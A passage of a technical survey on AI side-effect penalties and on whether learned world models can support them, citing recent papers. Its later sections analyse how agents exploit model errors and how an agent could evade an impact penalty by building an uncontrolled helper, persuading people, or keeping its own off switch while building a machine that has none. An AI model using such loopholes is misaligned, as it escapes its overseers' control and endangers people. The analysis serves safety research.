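A theorem in the appendix shows what any auxiliary goal can do, however meaningless. Suppose the agent can get from state $s$ to state $s'$, or back again, within $k$ steps. Then for every reward function $R$ with values between 0 and 1,

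$$\left|V_R(s) - V_R(s')\right| \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V_R$ is the most discounted reward the agent can collect. The agent can always go to the better state first, so being in the worse one costs it no more than $k$ steps' delay. With $\gamma$ at 0.97, as in the experiments, two states can differ by up to 33 in general, but by at most 2.9 if the agent can move between them in three steps. Pushing a crate that the agent can easily push back therefore incurs only a small penalty.

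But this guarantee requires the agent to return to exactly the same state, which it can never do in a room full of dust. The theorem is useful there only if the agent's description of the room leaves out the dust.

### A feature can be present and barely count

Large pretrained models seem well suited to providing such a description. Many learn from images and videos paired with text, and people write about broken vases far more often than about dust. Training a network to match pictures with captions therefore rewards it for distinguishing a broken vase from a whole one, but rarely for distinguishing one arrangement of dust from another.

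However, a representation can contain a feature without giving it much weight. Recent experiments show how little weight a feature can have in TwoRoom, a simple task where an agent has to get from one place to another in two rooms connected by a doorway. A small world model called LeWorldModel turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of 192 numbers, and predicts how the embedding will change when the agent acts. A planner uses these predictions to compare many sequences of actions and picks the one whose final embedding is closest to the goal's.

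*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) found that a linear formula could recover the agent's position from the embedding almost perfectly. Yet position accounted for less than 1 percent of the squared distance the planner used, and the agent reached only 7 percent of distant goals. The researchers left the world model unchanged and trained a small network on recordings of past behaviour to estimate how many steps apart two embeddings were. When the planner used this estimate instead of the distance, the agent reached 96.7 percent of the goals.

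*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar improvement, from 26 to 98 percent, and shows that the new measure takes walls into account. For pairs of places equally far apart in space, the new measure was 24 percent higher when a wall lay between them, while the original distance was 4 percent lower. A version that estimated the agent's position from the embedding and measured straight-line distance, ignoring the wall, reached 88 percent.

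An impact measure based on distances between embeddings could fail in the same way. The embedding might clearly encode that a vase is broken, yet place "broken" and "whole" closer together than morning and evening light. A more accurate world model would not necessarily help. Of the four versions of LeWorldModel that Singh compared, the one with the most accurate one-step predictions was among the worst at reaching distant goals.

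Learning the number of steps between two states corrects some of the weights, because differences that take more steps to cross then count for more. But both of these learned measures give the same number for going from a whole vase to a broken one as for going back, so they cannot represent irreversible damage.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, came closer to what relative reachability needs. They trained a network to estimate whether an agent can get from one embedding to another within a given number of steps, and swapping the two embeddings can change the estimate. On a navigation task with a wall, their full method raised success from 52.8 to 83.6 percent. They built it for planning, though, and its training labels would cause problems in a penalty. The labels mark one state as reachable from another if a recording shows the agent getting there in time,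 and they mark states from different recordings as unreachable from each other. A penalty could then count a state as lost only because nobody had recorded the route to it.

Even a perfect reachability estimate would show only that the agent can restore neither a broken vase nor disturbed dust, not which loss matters.

### Reversibility in pretrained features

The most direct evidence about pretrained features comes from robotics. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) studies robots that have to keep learning without anyone resetting the scene, so a single irreversible mistake, such as pushing an object off the table and out of reach, can end the training. It labels each situation as recoverable or not by saving the simulator's state and searching for a way back.

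They then tested whether Qwen2-VL, a model trained on images and text, could tell recoverable situations from unrecoverable ones in camera images. When they asked the model directly, it ranked an unrecoverable situation as worse than a recoverable one 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When they fitted a linear formula to the model's internal image features, using the simulator's labels, the figure rose above 95 percent. The features therefore contained the information, and labelled examples were enough to extract it. The resulting detectors did not work on very different kinds of tasks, because an object on the floor looks nothing like, say, a torn cloth.

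In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a world model on the features of DINOv2, a model pretrained on images, to stop a robot from spilling an open bag of sweets. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of the robot, and people labelled the images in which sweets had spilled. The system then worked out which situations made a spill unavoidable and took over before the robot reached them. It reduced spills by 63.6 percent for a robot that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag.

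This is a reachability calculation in a pretrained representation, but it tests only whether the robot can still avoid one particular failure, while relative reachability measures how many options the robot has lost overall. People supplied the weighting by labelling spills as failures, and the system would not stop the robot from scratching the table. The researchers suggested that a model trained on images and text could do the labelling in future.

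Other recent work on reversibility mostly avoids the question of how to represent the world. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates whether actions are reversible and rolls back bad ones, but it tests this method in two small environments and leaves deep neural networks to future work. *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* (Lee, 2025) detects irreversible states from how agents behave in them, without encoding the states themselves. For software agents, *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes five classes of reversibility and assigns them according to declared ways of recovering from an action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lets a designer replace the attainable utilities with any other scores, but leaves open where good scores would come from.

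Nobody seems to have published a test of relative reachability or attainable utility preservation in a large pretrained representation, though the parts for one now exist. A researcher could take features from a model trained on video and text, learn the successor measure over them, and define auxiliary goals such as "the vase is whole" or "the floor is dry" by fitting linear formulas to labelled images. The agent could then estimate how each action would affect hundreds of these goals at once.

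Somebody would still have to choose the goals and decide how much each one counts. This resembles the original problem of listing every vase, but the list could be much shorter, because one goal such as "things still work" might cover thousands of objects if the representation generalises well. The agent might also infer some of the weights from the room itself, using Rohin Shah and colleagues' idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase is still intact in a room full of busy people, they have probably been taking care not to break it, whereas dust on the floor suggests no such care. But this reasoning would give little protection to something that needs no care until a robot arrives, such as a hard drive full of family photographs at the back of a drawer.

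## How well can learned world models predict side effects?

The early experiments used a perfect simulator to generate rollouts. A robot in a kitchen or a program running a company's website would need a learned world model.

### Three kinds of world model

Some world models predict what a camera or other sensor will record. They may generate video or, like LeWorldModel, predict changes in a compressed version of the scene, which *RENEW* (2026) calls a latent representation. A robot could use either type to simulate physical events with and without its action, for example to predict whether a vase would slide off a table.

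Other world models are language models that predict in text how a website, computer or software tool will respond. Given the history of a session and a command to delete a customer's account, such a model might predict the confirmation message and the list of remaining accounts. A penalty could compare the records the model predicts after the command with those it predicts if the agent waits.

A language model can also turn a description of a situation into a world model written as a small program, which defines the possible states, the actions and the rules for moving between states. This kind of model suits relative reachability best, because a computer can search the program's states and find exactly which ones an action puts out of reach. The computer can also run the program twice with the same random numbers, which Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do outside a simulator.

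### What a penalty demands

The penalty depends on the difference between the future in which the agent acts and the one in which it waits. At most one of these futures will happen, so the agent can never check the difference directly.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) notes that a model trained on ordinary records of actions and results can learn what each action would cause, provided that the records cover the relevant actions and no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. Real records often fail the second condition. For example, if engineers restart a server mainly when they hear that it is failing, and the log omits those reports, a model may learn that restarts cause failures.

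Subtracting one forecast from another also makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose the model's estimate of each attainable value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors in the two forecasts are independent. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, an action with no effect receives an average penalty of 0.56, while an action with a real effect of 0.1 receives 0.57. Using more auxiliary goals doesn't remove this false penalty, since each goal contributes its own absolute difference. In the corridor from the earlier examples, breaking the vase changed one attainable value by 10, which would still be easy to detect. Errors that are the same in both forecasts cancel, so a mistake about the weather doesn't change the penalty if it affects both forecasts equally.

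Errors also accumulate over time. If a model predicts each step correctly 98 percent of the time, and any error makes the rest of the forecast wrong, a 50-step forecast is right with probability $0.98^{50}$, about 36 percent. If a penalty compares two such forecasts and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is $0.98^{100}$, about 13 percent. To get both right nine times out of ten, the model would need to be 99.9 percent accurate at each step. At that accuracy, a forecast of 1,000 steps, the length of the simulation that scores side effects in SafeLife, would still have only a 37 percent chance of being correct. This calculation overstates the problem when the errors concern irrelevant details, but it explains why a model can predict the next step well and still be of little use for predicting delayed damage.

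### Events the camera misses

Many side effects happen where the agent isn't looking. In the earlier example of the open front door, the wind knocks over the vase after the agent has left for the shop.

Video models are weak at predicting side effects. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested whether processes such as melting ice continue in generated video while the camera turns away, an object blocks the view or the lights go out. It found that current models have trouble separating what happens from what is visible.

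Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested 23 models on 9,600 videos. In one scene, the instructions say that a cat jumps from a bedroom floor onto the bed. The camera turns away and then back, by which time the cat should be on the bed. The models tended to resume events from where they were when the camera turned away. Making one family of models about ten times larger didn't help, and its score for the state of returning objects fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The failures were concentrated in changes that happen in place, rather than in objects moving elsewhere. This is a problem for side-effect penalties, because breaking, burning and spilling are largely changes in place.

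A model with this fault could predict that the vase stays intact whether or not the agent shuts the front door. The two predicted futures would then look the same, so the penalty for leaving the door open would be zero.

The scores are somewhat uncertain because both groups relied on AI judges. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such judges rate whether an object's return looks natural but can't verify where the object actually went. Lu and colleagues did, however, check their automatic scores against 2,547 human verdicts. *World Observer* proposes generating a panoramic video alongside the agent's own view so that the model tracks what the agent can't see, but a panorama doesn't show anything beyond the walls of the room.

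### Predicting how software will respond

Text models have an easier job in one respect, because software records much of its state explicitly. Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *GLOBEBENCH*. Each of the 1,632 test items gives a model the history of a session and a final action, and the model has to predict the response. The researchers got the correct answers by running the actions in real software or in simulators they had written. The items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.6 percent, while Grok 4.6 scored 28.1 percent.

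Thirty-two of the items test "side-effect propagation", which means that a change in one place shows up everywhere else it should. For instance, deleting an order might require updates to both the stock count and the customer's history. The term covers more than unwanted side effects, but a side-effect penalty would depend on predicting this kind of knock-on change. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to predict how environments respond to agents, passed 46.9 percent of these items, compared with a median of 39.1 percent for the 18 general-purpose models.

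That lead is only two and a half items, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that specialised training helps. The general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra passed 26 of the 32 items (81 percent). Across the whole benchmark, Qwen-AgentWorld scored 14.5 percent and was below the general-purpose median on 14 of the 19 skills.

Another result is weaker evidence against impact penalties than it looks. Average success was 43.5 percent when the action changed nothing, but 5.1 percent when it changed something that it did not name. Of the 977 items behind the lower figure, 945 are long artificial audits. In an audit, the final action is a request for a detailed report on things that have changed over a long session, and a single wrong value fails the whole answer. On the 24 items where Saban and colleagues measured the spread of an effect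 by comparing the software's state before and after, average success was 51.9 percent.

The audits do test one ability a penalty would need, keeping track of unstated facts. In one family of 76 audits, the right answer depends on values that change repeatedly but never appear in the session. GPT-6 Astra got these values right for 84 percent of the requests, and Grok 4.6 for 4 percent. Grok usually applied the rules correctly to its wrong value, so its answers looked consistent, and a penalty calculated from such a forecast would look reasonable but be wrong.

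Models did better on irreversible actions, which matter most to relative reachability. On 18 items that test whether destructive effects persist until a valid action reverses them, models averaged 60 percent, and the best, Qwen 3.8 Max, passed 17.

All these scores measure how well a model predicts one step from a correct history. They don't measure how quickly its forecasts go wrong when it has to build on its own earlier predictions.

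### World models written as programs

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write world models faithful to the situation, using code or a similar structured format. It cites reachability penalties and attainable utility preservation as methods that need an explicit model of states, actions and consequences.

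In the most controlled part of the study, five language models each modelled nine simple games three times. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a mechanical check that tested, for example, whether probabilities added up to 1. Only 28 matched the reference models the researchers had written. The average overlap with the reference was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three attempts at each game used identical prompts, but all three matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game.

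In the games, the language models mostly added things. Claude Opus 5, for example, invented bid amounts that the description ruled out and produced a model with 101 states. In open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out. For a story about a robot arranging seats at a dinner in Riyadh, Qwen's version had five possible endings and GPT's had two.

A mismatch with the reference isn't always an error, because two sensible people might divide a situation into different states. Djaffal and colleagues did not calculate any penalties, so their results don't show how often a mismatch would change one. The corridor example suggests that whether the penalty changes depends on the mistake. If a language model invented a second vase, undiscounted relative reachability would still give a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the first. The penalty would fall to 0 if the model invented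 a repair kit or left the vase out.

### How a learned model can cause side effects, or reveal them

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise warned about the danger of learned models leaving things out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022). They thought learned models could make side effects more likely but could also help planners avoid them.

People who build a planning model by hand usually write the goal at the same time. They have to think about what each action does, and the model tends to contain only what matters for the goal. Someone who uses a learned model may never have seen its list of features, or may not know how small an object must be to count as "small". People without training may also expect the system to fill in common sense. All of this makes it easier to omit something important from the goal. If the model has no feature for a vase, the user can't directly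 tell the planner to protect it.

On the other hand, a general-purpose learned model may include features that the user never thought about. A planner can then look for a plan that changes as few of them as possible, or one that leaves other agents able to reach their own goals. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The user only told the truck to reach the factory, but because the model represents oil and its effects, the planner can have the truck clean the oil off a few squares.

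The researchers wrote that model by hand and put the oil in it, so the example shows what a planner can do with the right features, but not that a learned model would have them. Language models now contain knowledge of oil, beavers and most other things a person might care about. But in the open-ended tests by Djaffal and colleagues, most of the language models still left expected parts of the situation out of the models they wrote.

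### Simulating an action before taking it

Agents that preview their actions already exist, mostly for websites and desktop software. Like WebDreamer (2025), the agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) simulates each candidate action one step ahead. If every candidate looks poor, the agent uses the reasons for rejecting them to propose new ones. In *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), the agent proposes five actions, the model predicts the resulting screens in words and then as images, and the agent picks the action whose result best fits the task. In *SafePred* (2026), the agent carries out an action directly only if it passes a safety check based on predictions.

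Better forecasts do not necessarily lead to better choices. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, studied an agent in which a language model proposes three actions at each step and then picks one. To find out how much a perfect world model would help, they saved the state of a virtual machine, carried out each action, took screenshots and restored the machine. With a tutorial for each task, their best agent completed 71.0 percent of 360 desktop tasks without any forecast and 72.3 percent with real screenshots from up to three steps ahead.

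Forecasts helped more when the agent had no tutorial. But Nguyen and colleagues found that a main weakness was the judge, which often failed to recognise whether the task was progressing or finished even when given the real future. An impact penalty would replace the judge with a formula, but this avoids the weakness only if something can extract the right features from the forecast for the formula to use.

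A forecast can also be accurate but leave out what matters. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a predicted web page keeps the evidence an agent needs to decide whether to go ahead, ask the user or stop. For instance, a prediction that "the form is submitted" might be true but omit that submitting it cancels a subscription.

The method used by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that some software agents could do without a world model. The agent could use a copy of the machine to compare what happens with and without an action. In their tests, the trial and live runs differed in fewer than 1 percent of states, mostly because of details such as advertisements. The method doesn't work for actions that affect things outside the machine, such as sending an email or a payment, because restoring the machine does not undo them.

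Madapathi's experiment is closer to an impact penalty because it tests whether an agent can avoid indirect harm. It uses small artificial worlds of 10 or 20 variables that influence one another. A planner simulates each candidate action for three steps and rejects it if one safety variable would cross a limit. Actions affect that variable only indirectly. The experiment scores violations on a scale where a planner that knows the true rules gets 0 and one that assumes nothing will change gets 1.

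In the smaller worlds, the best learned model scored 0.25, which means it prevented about three quarters of the avoidable violations. In the larger ones it scored 0.41, preventing about three fifths. This model used the real variables and learned which ones influence which. A version that first compressed the observations into its own variables scored 0.68 and 0.90, because changing one of its variables did not correspond to the intended change in the real variable. Even with the better model, the planner was told in advance which variable mattered, an advantage that an impact penalty would lack.

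Madapathi also withdrew a much stronger claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that the model reduced violations 36-fold. The earlier model had learned no causal links, and the task had only tested whether models could handle action values outside the range of their training data.

### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

A benchmark tests a world model on situations chosen by someone else, whereas an agent that plans with the model chooses its own and favours those where the model predicts good outcomes. Some of these situations look good only because the model is wrong.

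Suppose every available plan would cause damage worth a penalty of 1, and the model's estimates of that penalty have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the agent compares 100 plans, the lowest estimate will average about 0.25. If it compares 2,000, the lowest will average about zero. The agent will choose that plan because it looks harmless, and then do the full damage. Searching more plans makes the underestimate larger, even though the model is no less accurate.

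Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when an agent can vary its policy continuously, any world model that doesn't rate every policy the same either ranks all of them correctly or ranks some worse policy above a better one. Such a model therefore can't avoid exploitation by being coarse, meaning that it fails to distinguish some policies but never reverses their order.

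Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in predicting a single step, measured as the share of probability it puts on the wrong outcomes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model and reality cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than $\varepsilon$ each as long as

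$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is roughly the number of steps that count. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, an agent can collect at most 10 in total, and $\delta$ must be no more than about 1.2 percent to rule out reversals larger than a tenth of that maximum. When $\gamma$ is 0.996, the value that worked best in one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the maximum is 250. The same limit on reversals then requires $\delta$ to be no more than about 0.045 percent, nearly thirty times smaller.

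This guarantee covers the worst case, and a real agent may do better. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared the predicted and actual rewards of an agent on a simulated task and found only small differences. The paper suggests that the agent did not exploit its model because it planned only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. An agent with an impact penalty could replan too, but if it planned only a short way ahead, it would miss the delayed damage that rollouts are supposed to catch.

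In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded how exploitation develops. They trained one language model to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing every proposal would have taken too many resources, so they used a second language model's predictions of the results as the reward. This predictor picked the better of two proposals 72 percent of the time early in training, but only 37 percent of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing.

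The predictor had not changed, but the model making the proposals had moved towards ideas that the predictor overrated. One of these, a change to the training of a system called NanoChat, was predicted to improve results but made them worse. Its share of the proposals for NanoChat rose from 30 to 79 percent.

An agent trained with an impact penalty would be under similar pressure. If it gets more reward when the model predicts less impact, training will favour actions whose damage the model fails to predict. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that an inaccurate forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

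*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several partial remedies, which discourage an agent from going where its model is uncertain. These would combine well with an impact penalty, since both make the agent more cautious. But they work only if the model's uncertainty reliably indicates its errors, and a video model that freezes events off camera may give no sign of the error.

Four times during training, Lin and colleagues instead tested some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and gave it the real results. The predictor's final accuracy was 61 percent, and the share of proposals with the bad NanoChat change fell to 8 percent. A failed test in their setting wastes computing time, but to correct a model of side effects this way, the agent would have to carry out actions that the model rates as harmless, some of which would cause harm. A software agent could try them in a copy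 of its machine and a robot could practise on cheap vases in a laboratory, but neither would learn much about the effects on people outside those test settings.

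## What would still go wrong if the predictions were perfect?

A perfect world model would solve most of the problems in the last section, because it would have no errors that could build up or that an agent could exploit.

"Flawless" can mean two things. A model with complete information has the position of every particle and predicts one exact future for each action. A well-calibrated model has only the agent's sensor data, but its probabilities are right, so it rains on 30 percent of the days to which the model gives a 30 percent chance of rain. Some objections to impact penalties apply to only one kind of model, and others apply to both.

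### Tea and next month's weather

In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny difference now becomes a large difference later. If a household robot makes tea, it moves the air in the kitchen slightly, and some weeks later the weather may be unrelated to what it would have been if the robot had stood still. In a place where it rains one day in three, it will then rain in only one of the two futures on 4/9 of days. An impact measure that compares the futures day by day would penalize the robot for changing the weather on about 13 days of a 30-day month.

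Standing still incurs no penalty because it is the baseline, which creates what Lindner and colleagues call an inaction incentive. Any penalty weight $\lambda$ low enough to let the agent make tea is too low to prevent real damage, because a broken vase adds only 1 to the penalty of 13 that every action incurs. The problem is most serious when the world is highly sensitive to what they call typical actions, such as moving about, which an agent needs for almost any task. It is much less serious when the world is highly sensitive to the agent firing a weapon.

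Better prediction makes the problem worse. A mediocre forecaster would give a one in three chance of rain in both futures and find no difference between them, while a perfect one would find all 13 days on which they differ. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that an AI's limited foresight makes low impact easier to define, because it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. But limiting an agent's foresight would also stop it from noticing the side effects it is supposed to avoid.

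Ignoring fine detail is not enough, because coarse features include the weather. Naiff and Goel describe an example of Armstrong's in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced agent might predict better if it chose its own features, but the designer would then lose control over how coarse they are.

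In a chaotic world, measuring an agent's abilities works better than comparing exact states. A robot with the auxiliary goal of a dry floor can achieve it whether it makes tea or stands still, because it can shut the window when it rains. Krakovna argued in 2019 that an agent can't keep its actions reversible in a chaotic world but can still preserve its options, since breaking a vase makes any goal involving vases harder whatever the weather does. She expected chaos to stop being a problem once someone had found auxiliary goals that irrelevant details don't dominate. Relative reachability still has the problem if it counts exact states, because the states the robot can reach after making tea hardly overlap with those it can reach after standing still.

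Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities. Their penalty describes the world by a long list of coarse variables and takes the largest change in the probability of any combination of their values:

$$R = \max_{v}\;\big|P(v \mid \text{AI on}) - P(v \mid \text{AI off})\big|$$

In the tea example, the chance of rain on a given day is one third in both cases, so the robot has no impact on the weather. Their own example is an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. They argued that this should not count as high impact, since many small events could have swung an election that close.

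An impact penalty can miss a catastrophe if it measures how much the probability of any single combination of variables changes. With 1,000 independent yes-or-no variables, each combination has a probability of about $2^{-1000}$. An AI that forced one variable to "no" would change the probability of any combination by no more than that, so the penalty would be practically zero even if the variable was whether anybody is alive. Comparing the variables one at a time would avoid this. Lindner and colleagues recommended the general approach in 2021 and knew of no impact penalty that used it. Attainable utility preservation partly uses it, because its Q-functions average over possible futures in a world with chance events.

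Comparing probabilities works for the well-calibrated model but not for the all-knowing one. If the AI knows that apricots will elect Alice and biscuits will elect Bob, the probabilities are 1 and 0, and the penalty is as large as it can be. That is partly justified, because the AI can choose the winner by choosing the breakfast. But every other breakfast would also have enormous consequences that the AI could foresee, so a penalty that catches the deliberate choice would also punish innocent ones. Exempting unpredictable effects creates a different loophole. Krakovna worried that an agent that isn't penalized for such effects might cause them on purpose.

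No real agent can measure every air molecule, so in practice chaos is mostly a reason to compare probabilities or abilities instead of single futures. Chaos is still a problem to the extent that an agent can foresee consequences that nobody would hold a person responsible for.

### The chemical plant

Even if the agent counts exactly the right effects, a small effect may be deadly while a large one does no harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and can make the same product through several reactions, each of which produces different waste. The AI earns reward for production, and its penalty is the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant.

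Suppose an AI running a plant receives a penalty of $\lambda$ for each tonne of material released per day. One reaction releases 10 tonnes of oxygen a day, and another, equally productive, releases 2 tonnes of poison. The penalties are $10\lambda$ and $2\lambda$, so the AI prefers the poison at every positive $\lambda$. If the designer raises $\lambda$ far enough, the AI shuts the plant down. Even if the AI knows exactly who will fall ill downstream, the penalty stays the same because it depends only on mass.

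Mass is an unusually crude measure, and neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation uses it. But the AI's own options don't depend on clean drinking water, so those methods would penalize the poisoning only if the designer gave the AI an auxiliary goal that does. The value-difference formula that covers both penalties can include such goals and weights on them, but Lindner and colleagues consider how to choose them an open problem. They also point out that an ordinary impact penalty discourages unexpected benefits. If the AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while making its product, the penalty would give it a reason not to use it.

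### Learning the weights from a tidy room

The weights could come from the way people have already arranged their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into a method that needs no instructions or feedback at all. A robot arrives in a room where a person, Alice, has been living for some time. It considers various things Alice might care about, simulates how she would have behaved in each case, and finds the preferences that make the present room most likely:

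$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

Here $s_0$ is the room as the robot finds it, and $\theta$ is a list of weights on features such as the number of broken vases.

Suppose a careless person has an even chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room. The vase would survive ten crossings with probability $1/1024$. A careful person's vase would almost certainly survive, so an intact vase is about a thousand times more likely if Alice is careful than if she is careless. The carpet would look the same whether or not she minds people walking on it, so it provides little evidence about her preferences.

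The robot then adds these weights to its task reward. Shah and colleagues compared the method with relative reachability in small gridworlds, after tuning each method's trade-off with the task reward.

| What the robot should do | Relative reachability | Shah and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around a vase on its route | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | Succeeds | Succeeds |
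| Carry on picking apples, as Alice had, with no task reward | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running, when its reward only mentions reaching a door | Fails | Succeeds |
| Walk around a vase that Alice never went near | Succeeds | Fails |

Relative reachability fails the battery test because using a battery is irreversible and so counts as damage. The learned weights were also partly wrong. One battery had disappeared, so the robot concluded that Alice disliked batteries as well as wanting the train to run. The two explanations fitted the evidence about equally well, and here they led to the same behaviour.

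The last vase had survived without any care from Alice, so the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it. This happened when the robot knew where Alice had started. A robot that doesn't know her starting point also has to consider routes that would have taken her past the vase.

A flawless world model would help a good deal here, because the method assumes that the robot already knows how the world works. The method also relies on features that the researchers wrote by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned features and trained neural networks to simulate events backwards from the present. In some cases this approach could reproduce a skill, such as a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, from a single snapshot, but it still needed a simulator of the environment.

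In their example of what the method can't learn, Bob has been too busy to clean his messy room, so its state doesn't show how clean he would like it to be. A perfect model of Bob could predict what he would do with a free afternoon, but he might spend it at the beach and still prefer a clean room.

### Why not learn the values and drop the penalty?

Shah and colleagues' robot picks apples because it has worked out that Alice wants them. It has learned a goal as well as a list of things to leave alone, so a separate impact penalty seems to add little. In the discussion that Turner started in 2019, one commenter suspected that any description of the world that made impact measures work would require so much information from people that a designer could use it to learn their values directly.

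Naiff and Goel agree that an agent with a complete account of human values would not need an impact penalty, but they give several reasons why impact should be easier to learn than values. An agent that overestimates its impact only loses some performance. Crude proxies are also often good enough. Anything that made the moon disappear, for example, would change many things people care about, even if they don't care about the moon for its own sake. Finally, people agree more about what is important than about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that invading Poland was momentous.

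Likewise, the chemical plant's owner and its neighbours may disagree about whether the jobs justify the pollution, but neither would call poisoning the river minor. An AI could learn to treat the poisoning as major without settling their disagreement.

Naiff and Goel suggest that where people disagree, the agent could use the highest rating that anyone gives. This is cautious, but it can rule out almost every action when many people are consulted. If each of 1,000 people considered a different random 1 percent of actions too impactful, only about one action in 23,000 would be acceptable to all of them. A rating of how important an effect is, without whether it is good or bad, also still treats capturing carbon dioxide like releasing it.

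The objection is correct that the weights have to come from human values and can't be derived from any forecast of physical events. But that doesn't make the penalty pointless, because a designer may know roughly what matters long before knowing how to trade it off against everything else, and can build that rough knowledge into a penalty.

### The agent's options and everyone else's

Even perfect weights would not help if the penalty measured the wrong party's abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn to care for people, notes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect "the agent's own options". Turner had chosen to measure the agent's abilities largely for convenience.

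A delivery robot could change the lock on a storeroom and keep the only key. The staff can no longer get in, but the robot can still reach everything inside, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, and the robot's attainable utilities barely change. Even if the robot predicts the staff's annoyance in detail, neither measure depends on it.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a subtler version of this problem in gridworlds where an assistant moves boxes to help one person, the user, while a bystander tries to get somewhere else. The researchers measured *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions affect what happens next. A person who is equally likely to choose any of four actions has 2 bits of empowerment if each action leads to a different outcome, and 0 bits if they all lead to the same one.

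An assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment left a bystander with less empowerment than a reference assistant did in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied a lot with the assistant's objective, even when the layouts stayed the same. More capable assistants did not always do more damage.

Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures would miss much of this. A situation can remain reachable even though the bystander's actions no longer affect whether it happens, because the assistant now decides. Their results also suggest that basing the measure on one person's abilities instead of the agent's is not enough, since the assistant helped its user partly at the bystander's expense.

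### A helper that doesn't count

The mismatch also lets an agent get around the penalty. Naiff and Goel summarise Armstrong's argument that an agent forbidden to gain power can build a helper and let the helper have the power.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. If it builds a powerful helper that obeys its orders, it could use the helper to pursue either goal, which might raise each value to 15. The penalty, before scaling, is then $5 + 5 = 10$. But the agent could build a helper that ignores its orders and pursues only the agent's main task. The agent itself can do no more than before, so both goals are still worth 10 and the penalty is zero. The helper can then take control of the rest of the building without adding to the penalty, as long as it doesn't change the agent's own options.

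The trick works only if building the helper doesn't incur a large penalty and the agent doesn't control the helper once it starts to act. In Naiff and Goel's account, Armstrong found these conditions fairly easy to meet. The helper could also be a person whom the agent persuades to act for it.

An agent can't use a helper to get around a penalty for *losing* abilities. If the helper destroys things the agent could have used, the agent's options shrink and the penalty rises. Relative reachability counts only losses, so the argument in its original form doesn't apply to it. But Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful agent could still do damage with little penalty, because it would lose hardly any options by demolishing things it could rebuild.

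The argument is most damaging to attainable utility preservation, because Turner's agent left its off switch alone only when the penalty counted gains. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still describes counting both gains and losses as a safeguard against incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. An agent that can build helpers could follow this rule and leave its own off switch alone, yet still build a machine that has no off switch.

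A designer could try to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but this requires a definition of "helper" that includes a person the agent has talked into something without including everyone who has ever read its advice. The designer could instead measure the state of the world directly, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with their list of coarse variables. It then doesn't matter who caused a change, although chaos again makes the comparison difficult. A flawless model would help here because it could predict what the helper will do. Under the original formula, the penalty is still zero even though the agent can make the same prediction.

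### Keeping people hopeful

Measuring what people can achieve would show when a helper had taken away their options. But someone would have to decide whose forecast of people's success to use.

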